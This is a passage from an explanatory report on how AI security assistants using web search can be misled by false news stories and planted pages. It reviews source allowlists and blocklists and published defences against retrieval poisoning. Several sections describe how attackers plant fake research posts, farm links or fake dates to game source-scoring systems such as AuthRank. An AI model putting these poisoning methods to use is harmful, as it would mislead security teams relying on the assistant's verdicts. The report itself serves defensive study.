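- **Monday, 2 January.** The Post reported that the Yahoo login had set off the alert. Investigators had since found a common malware program called Neutrino on the laptop, but it probably had nothing to do with the Russian campaign.

The first two corrections were also wrong. In its first statement, the utility mentioned malware that it had not found. iMediaEthics' *U.S. Electric Grid not penetrated by Russian hackers, WashPost posts Editor's note* reprints the Post's editor's note, which still described the computer as "hacked". An assistant that stopped at that note would have concluded correctly that the grid was safe, but wrongly that someone had hacked the utility.

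The underlying error was in the government's list of indicators. A significant share of the IP addresses on it belonged to ordinary proxy servers, which both attackers and privacy advocates use. Robert Lee, founder of the security company Dragos, called the data "nearly useless" for finding Russian malware. A security assistant that checked the laptop in the accounts department against the same list would have raised the same alarm and cited a government report as its source.

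The false version stayed online after the correction. The web address of the Post's story contained the words "russian-hackers-penetrated-us-electricity-grid", as the link in emptywheel's *Your Weekly Alarming Anonymous Friday Night WaPo Dump Vermont Electrical Grid Edition* (2016) shows, and links like that preserve the withdrawn headline even after an editor rewrites the article. MPR News' *U.S. officials say Russia hacked a Vermont utility* (2016) has an editor's note about its new headline, but that headline still repeats the claim that Russia hacked the utility, and a photo caption refers to Russian malware on the laptop. In the Philippines, Inquirer's *Russians hacked into US power grid* (2016), which reproduces copy from the news agency AFP, still had its original headline in May 2026.

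### Three claims from 2018 to 2025

The Vermont story had a utility that knew what had happened on its own laptop. Later cases were harder to settle or took longer.

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on circuit boards made for the American server company Supermicro. The boards had supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The magazine cited 17 unnamed people, and news organisations worldwide repeated the story. Supermicro's shares fell about 40% on the day the story was published.

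Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story, and Bloomberg published their denials alongside it. Within days, the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. In December, Supermicro announced that an outside investigations firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, left the article online and published another long investigation of the company in February 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. That counts heavily against the story but can't rule out a secret operation, so an assistant should describe the claim as disputed.

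At the end of January 2024, the Swiss newspaper Aargauer Zeitung reported that criminals had taken over about three million smart toothbrushes and used them to knock a Swiss company's website offline. Its source was the security company Fortinet. English-language outlets, including the technology site Tom's Hardware, picked up the story about a week later. Security researchers doubted it almost immediately, partly because such toothbrushes usually connect to a phone by Bluetooth, not directly to the internet.

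Fortinet then said that the toothbrushes had been a hypothetical example in an interview, and blamed translation for the confusion. The newspaper's publisher objected that Fortinet had described the attack as real and had seen the text before publication. Both sides agree that no evidence of the attack has appeared. Tom's Hardware updated its article instead of deleting it.

In April 2025, researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security published a working paper claiming that about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks had used AI. MIT Sloan promoted the figure in an article that September. Around the end of October, the security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins criticised the paper, which claimed, with little or no evidence, that well-known ransomware groups used AI. MIT then took the paper down and said it was being revised, but archived copies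 remain available.

Nothing in this record shows that the paper was meant to deceive. But Safe Security sells cyber-risk products, and a reader could reasonably have asked for more evidence for that reason alone.

### What an automatic search finds years later

Agents often choose which results to open from titles and short extracts, the parts of a page that editors are least likely to correct. If an agent then opens the page, chunking may separate the editor's note from the false claim, as it could with Symantec's notice.

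Someone searching for the Vermont incident would find dozens of articles that seem to confirm one another. Most of them go back to one Post story, which relied on officials who had apparently misread a report about a single connection to an IP address. An assistant that counted origins, as in the earlier voting example, would treat these articles as a single piece of evidence, but only if it could trace them to their source. It couldn't trace them all the way on the web, because the officials were anonymous.

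People who write corrections also rely on one another's work. Kalev Leetaru's Forbes chronology of the Post's rewrites drew more than 173,000 views in its first week, according to *'Fake News' And How The Washington Post Rewrote Its Story*, published on the blog of his own GDELT Project. Snopes and Vermont Public Radio drew heavily on the chronology. Leetaru's account was apparently sound, but an attacker who wanted to discredit a genuine threat report could publish one detailed "debunking" and let others summarise it.

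A security assistant can't settle these disputes by preferring the newest page. The January 2002 version of the SULFNBK.EXE warning was newer than Symantec's refutation, and Bloomberg's 2021 article is newer than the denials of 2018. Dropping every disputed source could also remove true reports, since companies can deny those as well as false ones.

An assistant cannot tell from the pages repeating an alert whether someone lied. The person who started the SULFNBK.EXE warning had a real virus, and the Vermont alert began with a real match, but planted material such as the 2021 fake research blog leaves much the same trail of confident claims, copies and accurate details. Motive matters less in judging an alert than whether anything outside the chain of copies supports the claim.

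Motive does affect whether a report gets corrected. Editors corrected the Vermont story within a day because they cared about their newspaper's reputation and because the utility had a spokesman who could contradict them. Fortinet and Supermicro could also contradict reports about them. When a planted page describes an attacker's domain as harmless, the domain's owner has no reason to ask for a correction.

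## Restricting which web sources an assistant may search and cite

A company can decide which websites its security assistant reads, even though it can't correct the false pages on the web. An allowlist names the only sites the assistant may use, while a blocklist names sites it may not use. Both filter by address, regardless of what a page contains.

### Four places to apply a list

The best place to apply a list of permitted sites is the search request. The assistant sends the list with its query, and the search engine fills the results with pages from those sites. If software filters the results afterwards and seven of ten come from excluded sites, the model has only three pages to read, even if more permitted pages ranked lower.

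Filters at this second stage often don't check whether a source is trustworthy. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, newer versions let Claude write and run code that discards irrelevant results before they reach the model. A fake report about the domain under investigation would pass this filter because it is relevant.

An agent that opens pages also needs limits on which pages it can open, because a link on a permitted site can lead anywhere. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that a list for web search can contain a path, such as example.com/blog, but that a list for web fetch, which opens pages, matches whole domains only. If a customer blocks one section of a website, its pages stay out of the search results, but Claude can still open them if it finds their addresses. In the Claude apps, Anthropic applies the list of allowed network hosts to page fetching and shell commands,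 but not to web search.

Restricting only which sources an assistant may cite is the weakest option. *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical response into the answer, the references cited beside it, and the sources, which are all the pages the system accessed. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cites only a few of the pages it reads. An assistant that read a fake report but cited only Microsoft would look more trustworthy but be no safer, because the report could still influence its answer.

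The complete list of sources is still useful for checking whether a restriction works. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a setting that returns every address the model consulted. A developer used it to test a blocklist. Their post on OpenAI's forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, reports that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases (about 6%). One developer's test doesn't establish a general fault, but a company could run the same check and reject any answer that drew on a blocked site.

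### What the vendors' search tools allow

Companies that build their own assistants can rent a search tool from a model vendor, and the controls they get depend on the vendor.

| Search tool | Allowlist | Blocklist | If nobody sets a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, web search in its Responses interface | Up to 100 domains | Up to 100 domains | Searches the live web unfiltered |
| Anthropic, web search tool | Yes, but a very long list can cause an error | Yes, but not alongside an allowlist | Searches unfiltered |
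| Google, Grounding with Google Search | None described | 2,000 domains by default | Excludes no domains |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | None described | None described | Searches the web, except in a US government version |

Unless a company changes the settings, all four allow access to the open web or something close to it. Anthropic's platform for hosted agents also turns web search on by default. OpenAI supports the filters only in its newer search interface. It also offers a mode that reads only cached pages, which would presumably miss anything published since the last crawl.

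With Google's tool, a customer can exclude sites but can't limit the search to a chosen set. Exclusion does little against a fake research blog on a new domain, because customers can't block a site by name before they know it exists. A separate setting blocks sites above a chosen level of phishing suspicion. Google supports neither control in the Gemini API, its simpler interface for developers. Parallel, a search company whose service can replace Google's in Gemini, lets customers list sites to allow or exclude, with up to 200 entries in total. An entry can be a domain, a path or an ending such as .gov.

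Google also sells a version intended for regulated industries, such as finance and healthcare, that searches a smaller index. Google, not the customer, decides what goes into that index.

Administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot can turn web search on or off for groups of users, but Microsoft describes no way for them to choose individual sites. Microsoft's web search tool for developers does offer domain filtering.

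### One investigation, ten results

Suppose the domain the laptop contacted has been online for a few weeks, and a search for it returns ten pages. The allowlist in this example contains large security vendors, government agencies and GitHub, where many software makers publish their code. The blocklist contains forums, question sites and reputation pages. The third list allows any of the million most popular sites.

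| Result | What it contributes | Allowlist | Blocklist | Popularity list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake report on an unknown security firm's new site | False | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| The same claim in a stranger's GitHub project | False | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Forum comment repeating it | False | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Reputation page showing no detections | Misleading | Removed | Removed | Kept |
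| Copy of the fake report on a hacked university server | False | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Newspaper article about the domain's former owner | Out of date | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Independent researcher's blog calling the domain malicious | True | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| Forum thread by administrators who found the malware | True | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Large vendor's threat report naming the domain | True | Kept | Kept | Kept |
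| Government guide to fake software updates | General advice | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Without a list, six pages support the wrong conclusion and three support the right one. The blocklist leaves four wrong and two right, which is the same ratio. The popularity list leaves five wrong and two right, a slightly worse ratio. The allowlist does best, leaving one of each.

The tie depends on the large vendor having already published its report. A week earlier, the attacker's GitHub page would have been the only page on the allowlist that mentioned the domain, and it is on a site the assistant's owner trusts. Without GitHub on the list, only the general guide would remain, and the assistant should answer "inconclusive". These pages are invented and other examples would give other ratios, but the same danger applies to any short allowlist that includes one open site.

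### Strangers' pages on trusted sites

Many reputable sites besides forums let anyone publish. Liu and colleagues counted 2,125 requests to unblock addresses under weebly.com, a service for building websites, and 146 under blogspot.com. Weebly is popular and legitimate, but attackers also use it to host malicious pages. OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters cover a site's subdomains automatically, so allowing weebly.com admits every Weebly customer. Allowing only a single subdomain, or a path such as one company's section of GitHub, is safer. Anthropic's search tool accepts paths, but its page-opening tool would need a different rule.

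A ranking of popular websites is one possible starting point for an allowlist. Liu and colleagues tested such rankings for a related purpose, preventing wrong blocks. They collected daily copies of four public rankings from January 2019, with the longest-running continuing until April 2024. They reduced each address in the complaints about wrong blocks to its registered domain and counted a match if that domain had appeared on any ranking on any day. Only about 38% of the domains matched. A real allowlist would cover fewer because it uses the ranking as it stands.

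Matching is also no proof of safety. About 49.2% of the unblock requests concerned subdomains of sites that had appeared on a ranking at least once. An allowlist of whole sites would have let those requests through, along with any attacker using the same hosts. (The 49.2% counts requests and the 38% counts registered domains, though there were too few repeat requests about the same site to explain the whole gap.)

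A longer ranking wouldn't solve the problem. About half the domains in the complaints ranked below five millionth in a list based on Chrome users' browsing. Lists of one million already include many malicious domains, and Liu and colleagues warn that extending them to five or ten million could let an unacceptable number of attackers through. Popularity lists will usually leave out a small firm's own website, which is often the best account of what its domain is for.

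### Domains that change hands

An allowlist entry reflects someone's judgment of a site on the day they added it. The vendor in Liu and colleagues' study admits a domain through the popularity rankings only if it has appeared consistently in the top million for the past 30 days. That rule should stop a site whose owner inflates its traffic for a day or two, but it won't stop an established domain that an attacker buys or breaks into, because people keep visiting it. The vendor therefore lets some of its detectors raise alerts about allowlisted domains, for example when someone has hacked the website. An assistant's source list needs the same exception.

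Blocklists go out of date as well. Reviewers upheld all 49 complaints in which the customer argued that the detection was old. Attackers commonly register a malicious domain for about a year, so a verdict from several years ago probably applies to a previous owner.

### The first report of a new threat

The independent researcher in the example was correct, but the allowlist excluded their blog. Any allowlist has this weakness, since nobody can include a researcher they haven't heard of.

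Figures from Liu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a curated collection misses. Their vendor's reviewers rejected 2,418 complaints about detections because they judged the domains malicious. The vendor's collection of security blogs and articles mentioned the domain in 1,675 of these cases, or about 69%. In the other 31%, an assistant confined to the collection would have found nothing. Customers often complained months after the detection, which gave writers time to cover the domains, so the share would probably be lower for domains in their first week. The study doesn't show how many of the missing domains an open search would have found.

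### Filtering addresses automatically

Software can also judge each address as the assistant encounters it, which would save people from maintaining a list. Luo and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) tested this after measuring how often AI search services cite harmful sites.

The researchers collected more than 24,000 addresses from three public databases of malicious sites and narrowed them to 325 working, manually checked ones. They asked seven services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Grok, about a sample of 100. The queries were lists of keywords, the addresses themselves or ordinary questions. The researchers rated 47% of the responses as risky, and 34% cited the harmful content directly. Asking about the address itself, as security assistants mostly do, raised the risk, and asking ordinary questions lowered it.

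The defence is an agent with two tools. One uses GPT-4o to revise the answer, and the other is a classifier that looks for signs of a malicious address. Together they dealt with about 83% of the high-risk responses, more than a warning in the prompt did. The conference version of the paper reports that the defence lost about 10.7% of the available information. A preprint reports that it labelled 34.42% of harmless addresses as malicious on average. The two figures measure different things, since the system may flag an address and still keep some of the page's content. At the preprint's rate, if a search returned five harmless pages and the mistakes were independent, the classifier would wrongly flag at least one of them 88% of the time.

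The test was also easier than dealing with planted pages. Luo and colleagues excluded sites where hackers had added a subdomain or path to a harmless domain, so the test didn't cover cases like the hacked university server. All 100 sites came from databases of known threats, which a blocklist could have copied. A fake research blog wouldn't be in those databases, and its address might not look suspicious.

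### Open search, a curated list or licensed feeds

Open search returns the first report of a threat and small companies' own websites, but it also returns planted pages. It suits analysts who will read the sources and have time to question them.

If an assistant can only search a curated list of sources, an attacker can't mislead it just by putting up a new site. The attacker must publish on a listed site, break into one or buy one. This is possible, as the ranking fraudsters' hijacked servers show, but it is harder and gives someone else a chance to notice. The listed sources will have no information on many new domains, and the assistant must then report that it found nothing.

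Licensed feeds have editors but still contain mistakes. Nearly 24,000 of the addresses unblocked by the vendor in Liu and colleagues' study had been flagged only by outside feeds, some of which are free. Those verdicts usually came without further context, and the vendor's researchers tended to take longer to review them. Feeds also focus on threats, so they rarely explain what a harmless domain is for. An assistant limited to feeds would be hard to fool into clearing a domain, but it would leave many small businesses blocked.

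For an assistant that can close alerts by itself, a curated list of sources plus feeds seems the best default. Analysts can keep open search as a separate tool, with its results marked as unvetted.

### Who should maintain the list, and how often

The company's own threat intelligence team should manage the list of allowed sites, with one named person responsible for it. A vendor can supply a starting set, but the company knows which suppliers and software it uses. Analysts should be able to propose sites but not add them during an investigation, because they will most want to add the site with the only page about the domain they are investigating, and the attacker may have written that page. Anthropic offers a suitable organisation-wide list that an individual request can narrow but can't widen.

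Software can check every listed site daily for a change of registration or a report of a break-in, and suspend an affected entry until someone reviews it. A person should consider proposed additions weekly, since a new researcher's reports are most useful while the threat is new, and review the whole list every three months. These intervals are a matter of judgement, but waiting for complaints is too slow. In Liu and colleagues' data, half of the wrong blocks that customers reported were discovered more than 120 days after the detection.

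The team also needs to know which sources the list excludes. When the restriction is part of the search request, excluded pages never appear in the results, so nobody can see that a useful blog is missing. The team could find sources to add by rerunning a sample of old searches without the list and showing the results to a person instead of the assistant.

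## Scoring the trustworthiness of a source

A list of approved sites is no help in judging a researcher or small company that isn't on it. Two published systems instead try to judge each source as it turns up in search results. IOBHunter, which Liu and colleagues built at Palo Alto Networks and the University of California, Irvine, looks for evidence on other pages that a page is trustworthy, and then for evidence that those pages are trustworthy too. AuthRank, from Jia and colleagues, scores a document by how much the other documents in a collection seem to build on it.

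### Vouching for the voucher

IOBHunter works on domains that the vendor's detectors have already flagged, and it looks only for evidence that they are harmless. Liu and colleagues based the approach on security certificates. A browser accepts a website's certificate if it can trace a chain of signatures back to an organisation on its own short list of trusted ones. Web pages make a much weaker chain because nobody signs them, their wording can be ambiguous, and there is no agreement about which sites deserve trust.

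IOBHunter's short list has a single entry, government websites. The search goes like this:

1. IOBHunter searches the web for the flagged domain. If that is a subdomain, and the vendor's records show the same owner for the main domain, it searches for the main domain too.
2. A language model reads each result. It checks that the page really concerns the domain and ties it to a legitimate application or organisation. It rejects pages from sites where anyone can post, and from services that merely list technical data about domains.
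3. If a page that passes is on an official government site, IOBHunter has its trusted evidence and stops.
4. Otherwise the site that published the page becomes the subject of the next search.

After three rounds without reaching a government site, the system gives up.

Trust passes back down the chain under three rules. A domain and its subdomains share trust if they have the same owner, which excludes hosting services such as Weebly. A page inherits trust from its site unless the public can publish there. A domain inherits trust from a page that describes the domain's legitimate use.

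The first rule has a gap when criminals use domain shadowing, which means adding their own subdomain inside a legitimate company's account. Ownership records would presumably still show the company, so the subdomain would share the company's good reputation.

The paper's worked example is hillcrestfoods.com, a harmless domain that the vendor had flagged by mistake. The first search found the domain on Datanyze and ZoomInfo, two services that sell information about businesses, and both tied it to a real company. The second search completed the chain by finding mentions of Datanyze on the California attorney general's website and of ZoomInfo on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator.

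The SEC page is good evidence that ZoomInfo is a real company, but no evidence that anyone at the SEC has checked what ZoomInfo publishes about a food company. IOBHunter also stores its verdicts on sources to save time, so a directory that passes once can be used as trusted evidence for every business it lists. If the directory copies some entries from companies' own websites, a fake company with a decent website might be listed. Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

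Liu and colleagues chose government sites as their starting point because officials should check what they publish. They also argue that people who break into government sites usually deface them, and that describing a malicious domain there would draw attention to it. That seems too optimistic, because the false Royal Caribbean telephone number in The Points Guy's investigation came from a hacked page on a US federal government site, where someone had planted inconspicuous, plausible text. The SEC also publishes filings that companies write about themselves. Liu and colleagues list the robustness of this starting point as future work in their conference slides.

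Even so, the chain would probably stop the fake post about the update server. The post would pass the first checks, since it names a legitimate use and sits on what looks like a company's own blog. IOBHunter would then search for the company, ExampleSec, and should find no government page that mentions it, because the firm doesn't exist. It would reject the post without assessing its claims about certificates and packet records.

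### What the 99% precision measures

Liu and colleagues tested IOBHunter on old complaints about blocked domains, using those for which a web search had turned up possible evidence of legitimacy. The vendor had upheld 66,639 of these complaints and rejected 669. With GPT-4o as the language model, the results were:

| | Complaint upheld | Complaint rejected |
|---|---|---|
| IOBHunter found trusted evidence | 45,591 | 359 |
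| IOBHunter found none | 21,048 | 310 |

Its precision, the share of its positive findings that were right, was 99.2% (45,591 of 45,950). Its recall, the share of upheld complaints for which it found evidence, was 68.4% (45,591 of 66,639), though the abstract gives 68.6%. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, came within about two points on both measures.

The precision overstates how well IOBHunter works, because the vendor had upheld 99.0% of the complaints in the test. A program that always answered "harmless" would have had a precision of 99.0%. A more useful measure is how often IOBHunter found trusted evidence for each kind of complaint, which was 68% for the upheld ones and 54% for the rejected ones, a small difference.

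The 359 findings in the rejected column are less alarming than they look, though. In 336 of them, attackers had broken into a legitimate website and were still using it when the customer complained. IOBHunter was right about the owner. Another 17 were subdomains of security-testing tools, which both defenders and criminals use, and the researchers count five as possible real errors. (That leaves one case unexplained.)

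IOBHunter also checks for solid evidence of malice, so that it doesn't clear hacked sites. If a domain has both this and trusted evidence of legitimacy, the system labels it compromised rather than a false alarm. Solid evidence means a report on a hand-picked security blog, malicious behaviour when the vendor runs the site's content in a test environment, or flags from more than five VirusTotal engines. An attacker's unused domain would have none of these, so its label would depend entirely on the chain of sources vouching for it.

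The study doesn't report how many of the 669 rejected domains were registered by attackers. It also doesn't describe anyone planting pages to fool IOBHunter. The 99% therefore measures how well the system handles accidental errors by detectors, and its resistance to planted pages is still unknown.

### Ignoring Reddit and Instagram

Of the 21,048 upheld complaints for which IOBHunter found no evidence it classed as trustworthy, 13,443 had evidence of legitimacy on social media platforms such as Reddit and Instagram. The researchers reviewed these cases and judged the evidence valid. If IOBHunter had accepted it, recall would have risen from 68% to about 89%.

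Liu and colleagues deliberately exclude such evidence because anyone can open an account, link it to a malicious domain and describe the domain as a shop. As a result, they miss about one in five upheld complaints. Many of those presumably come from small businesses whose only other presence online is an Instagram page, the customers that a web search was supposed to help.

The researchers suggest that a later version could build profiles of social media users and accept the reputable ones. That would stop a two-day-old account like the one that promoted pytoileur, but it would do less against the accounts in Netcraft's Solana case, which had believable histories. Leaving social media out seems right for a system that may one day clear domains without human review. The researchers also note that even untrusted evidence can be useful in some settings, and an analyst on the phone with a blocked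 supplier would want to see the Instagram page.

### The 2025 trial

The vendor then ran IOBHunter for two months on live detections in shadow mode, where it recorded its findings but changed no verdicts by itself. It found trusted evidence for 6,571 of the 16,033 domains for which a search returned anything usable.

| Outcome after human review | Domains |
|---|---|
| False alarm, which the vendor then unblocked | 4,338 |
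| Legitimate site that attackers had compromised | 2,051 |
| Error by IOBHunter | 182 |

The errors make up 2.8% of the findings. But compromised sites stay blocked, so it's fairer to compare the errors with the false alarms. If the vendor had let IOBHunter unblock domains on its own, up to 182 of 4,520 decisions, or 4%, would have been based on bad evidence. The paper doesn't report how many of the 182 domains were malicious. For the 9,462 domains where IOBHunter found no trusted evidence, the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with IOBHunter each time.

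The slides oversell the trial in two places. They credit IOBHunter with correcting thousands of false alarms automatically, but according to the paper, the vendor's researchers confirmed the cases by hand. They also call it more than 700 times as effective as Tranco, a ranking of popular websites, because only 6 of the 4,338 false alarms were among Tranco's top million. But IOBHunter ran after the vendor's allowlists, which include that ranking, so the ranking had already been used to filter out false alarms.

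Searching is the slow and expensive part. A search took 35.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for GPT-4o to analyse the results. Searches cost $35 per thousand, so searching once for each of the roughly 1.07 million domains in the trial would cost about $37,000. The cost would be negligible for an assistant that investigates a few hundred alerts a day, but the delay would still be a problem. Google's triage agent finishes an investigation in about 60 seconds, and two rounds of IOBHunter's searches would take longer.

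Expired domains remain a problem because a buyer gets the old owner's endorsements along with the name. Liu and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the registration date, which privacy rules leave public, and discarding evidence from before a change.

### Scoring documents by what builds on them

AuthRank adapts PageRank, the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages by the links they received. Threat reports in a company's database rarely link to one another, and a report may cite an older one to refute it. Jia and colleagues therefore use a language model, Gemma 2, to infer the links. The model reads two documents and rates from 0 to 1 how far the second continues the discussion in the first. AuthRank treats the later document as citing the earlier one, with the rating as the weight of the link. To save computing time, the model compares only documents whose cosine similarity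 is above 0.5.

They also tried linking individual claims instead of documents. This separated genuine from planted material well, but it produced so many small claims that they couldn't convert the claim scores into document scores.

The basic score of document $d_i$ is

$$\alpha(d_i) = \frac{1-\beta}{n} + \beta \sum_{d_j \in L_{\text{in}}(d_i)} \frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_{d_k \in L_{\text{out}}(d_j)} w_{jk}}\,\alpha(d_j)$$

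where $n$ is the number of documents, $\beta$ is 0.85, $L_{\text{in}}$ holds the documents that cite $d_i$, $L_{\text{out}}$ holds the documents that $d_j$ cites, and $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the link from $d_j$ to $d_i$. In words, every document starts with the same small amount. Each one also passes 85% of its score on to the documents it cites, and splits it according to the weights.

AuthRank then reduces the scores of old documents. If a document is $t$ months old and $r$ is the age at which its value starts to fall, the score is multiplied by

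$$\tau = \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - \lambda\,(t - r)\bigr) \quad \text{for } t > r$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so a document loses one percentage point of its original score for each month past $r$. Next comes author credit, which is the average reduced score of the author's earlier documents. AuthRank adds this to the document's own reduced score to get a sum $s$. It then rescales the sums so that the lowest in the collection, $s_{\text{low}}$, becomes 0 and the highest, $s_{\text{high}}$, becomes 1:

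$$\text{AuthRank} = \frac{s - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

The four documents from the earlier ranking example show how this works. Suppose a security firm wrote the guide to investigating unknown domains 32 months ago, and the report on a different suspicious domain 6 months ago. The report builds on the guide. The planted post is new and resembles both, with a weight of 0.6 for the report and 0.3 for the guide. The article about passwords is 62 months old and has no links. Nobody cites the planted post, so it has only its starting amount, 0.15/4 = 0.0375. The other two scores are

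$$\alpha(\text{report}) = 0.0375 + 0.85 \times \tfrac{0.6}{0.9} \times 0.0375 \approx 0.0588$$

$$\alpha(\text{guide}) = 0.0375 + 0.85 \times \left(0.0588 + \tfrac{0.3}{0.9} \times 0.0375\right) \approx 0.0981$$

With $r$ set to 12 months, the guide keeps 80% of its score and the password article keeps 50%. The report's author credit comes from the guide. An author with no earlier documents gets zero here, though the paper's formula is undefined in that case.

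| Document | Similarity to the query | Basic score | After ageing | Author credit | AuthRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted post | 0.97 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Report on another domain | 0.86 | 0.0588 | 0.0588 | 0.0785 | 1.00 |
| Guide to unknown domains | 0.80 | 0.0981 | 0.0785 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Article about passwords | 0.60 | 0.0375 | 0.0188 | 0 | 0.00 |

To give the model $k$ documents, AuthRank first takes the $2k$ most similar and then keeps the $k$ of those with the highest authority scores. With $k = 2$, it considers all four documents and keeps the report and the guide, dropping the planted post that came first on similarity. Neither remaining document mentions the laptop's domain, so the model should answer that it doesn't know. Jia and colleagues use two passes because combining similarity and authority in a single score let well-regarded documents crowd out relevant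 ones. AuthRank also gives the model the scores and instructs it to take them into account.

An honest warning from an unknown researcher would get the same numbers in the table as the planted post, so it would disappear too. The researchers call this a real drawback because the first report of a threat matters most, but they didn't measure how often it happens.

### AuthRank under test

The larger of the two tests used MS MARCO, a standard collection of questions and passages that answer them, with one to five planted documents per question. Jia and colleagues report that AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases, presumably meaning percentage points. MS MARCO doesn't list authors or dates, so the test didn't cover author credit or ageing. Dates also determine which document cites which, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers set the direction of links without them.

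The second test used the five questions about attacker groups.

| Question | Best genuine source | Its score | Best planted score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear's country | Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
| Fancy Bear's nature | CrowdStrike blog | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Lazarus Group's targets | Wikipedia | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
| Scattered Spider's purpose | None retrieved | – | 0.22 | Declined to answer |
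| Scattered Spider's name | Cyware blog | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

Genuine and planted sources scored far apart wherever the search found a genuine one. The fourth question shows a limit of reranking, which can only reorder what the first pass returns. Ten planted passages filled that pass, so the score could only serve as a warning to the model against using any of them, which was still a good result.

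On the fake update domain, where AuthRank changed the answer from "benign" to "unknown", the planted post scored 0.05 and the genuine document that replaced it scored 0.21. That is still a low score, since the best planted score on each of the five group questions was higher. The model declined to answer because it treated all the scores as low. The paper gives no cut-off for a low score, so another model might have treated the same scores differently.

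There are too few cases to tell how often AuthRank works. The rescaling also makes scores relative, so the best document in any collection gets a 1 even if the whole collection is poor.

AuthRank would also be harder to use in an assistant that searches the live web. The method scores a fixed collection in advance, and the researchers needed a few hours to build theirs. Pages that a search engine returns during an investigation have no score yet, so the system would have to link them to the collection on the spot or give them the low score of an unknown source.

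### Attackers who know about the score

Jia and colleagues assumed an attacker who tries to get a post retrieved but doesn't know that AuthRank exists. An attacker who knew could publish under a respected author's name, or write further posts that build on the first. In the worked example, four later posts that cite only the planted one would raise its basic score from 0.0375 to 0.0825, just above the guide's score after ageing. Search engines have fought the same trick, known as link farming, for most of their history.

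Attackers can also exploit the guessed links. The researchers noticed that genuine and planted documents were wrongly linked, largely because the planted ones also contained true statements. The fake research blog that Weidemann described was full of accurate analysis of known vulnerabilities. Later reports would seem to continue that kind of analysis, so a false post on the blog would benefit from the author's record.

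Dates are also easy to fake. A planted post that claims to be two years old could collect links from genuine reports that came out after its supposed date. A company that uses such a score should count from the day its own system first saw the page and ignore the date printed on it.

AuthRank also scores the document as a whole, regardless of who wrote each sentence. Its top source on two of the five questions was Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. A false sentence added to a Wikipedia article would get the article's score of 0.92. IOBHunter's rule against sites where the public can publish would presumably exclude Wikipedia. The researchers suggest starting from a small set of verified authors, or requiring several authors to agree, but have not tested either.

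### Defences that compare the documents with one another

Other defences ignore where documents came from and look only at what they contain. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one called RobustRAG. The model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, or small group of passages, without seeing the others. The system then counts how many answers contain each keyword, drops the rare keywords, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. A single planted passage can add only one to the count of any keyword, however persuasive it is.

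RobustRAG offers a mathematical guarantee, which neither IOBHunter nor AuthRank does. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, it answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a limited number of planted passages contained. Their tests mostly assumed one planted passage among ten. The success rate of two known attacks fell from over 90% to roughly 10%.

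The guarantee requires more useful genuine passages than planted ones, and a data void has no useful genuine passages. To see what happens then, suppose the search for the laptop's domain returns ten passages. Nine don't mention the domain, so the model answers "I don't know" nine times, and RobustRAG leaves those answers out of the count. The tenth is the attacker's post. RobustRAG keeps a keyword if its count reaches

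$$\mu = \min(\alpha \cdot n,\ \beta)$$

where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) and $\beta$ (a whole number) are settings, unrelated to the same letters in AuthRank. With $n = 1$, the threshold can't be higher than 1. "Harmless" appears once, so it survives and becomes the answer. Xiang and colleagues are open about this, and point out that a person with only those passages couldn't do better. A person could still notice that the only witness was a stranger, which is the one thing that AuthRank would add.

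*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is designed for cases where most of the retrieved documents are planted. It first sorts the documents into two clusters by embedding. Planted documents with a common purpose tend to have similar embeddings, so it discards a cluster that is suspiciously tight. The model then writes out relevant information from its training, compares this with the remaining documents, and answers from whichever it rates as more reliable.

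On MS MARCO with Llama 3.1 8B, at a poisoning rate of 100%, the unprotected system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. RobustRAG lowered that to 68%, while TrustRAG lowered it to 5% and got 87% of its answers right. TrustRAG takes about twice as long as an unprotected system, and RobustRAG takes about twelve times as long because it makes many separate calls to the model.

These results are excellent, but they come from questions that the model can largely answer unaided. Llama 3.1 8B got 75% of the MS MARCO questions right with no documents. Its training data contains nothing about a domain that someone registered last week, so the second stage would have no knowledge to check the post against.

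The first stage wouldn't help with a single post either, because clustering needs several similar documents. With one planted document and the model Mistral Nemo, the attack succeeded 43% of the time against the unprotected system and 44% with only the clustering stage on. The second stage reduced this to 12%. Clustering could also do harm in threat intelligence, where a dozen news sites often rewrite the same vendor's report. Those articles would cluster together and share many phrases, much as planted copies do.

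Jia and colleagues propose using AuthRank alongside such defences, since AuthRank assesses the source and the others assess the content. Combining them makes sense for a well-known attacker group, where the search returns both genuine and planted documents. They haven't yet tested the combination or compared AuthRank directly with either system.

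## What a web page should be allowed to change in a verdict

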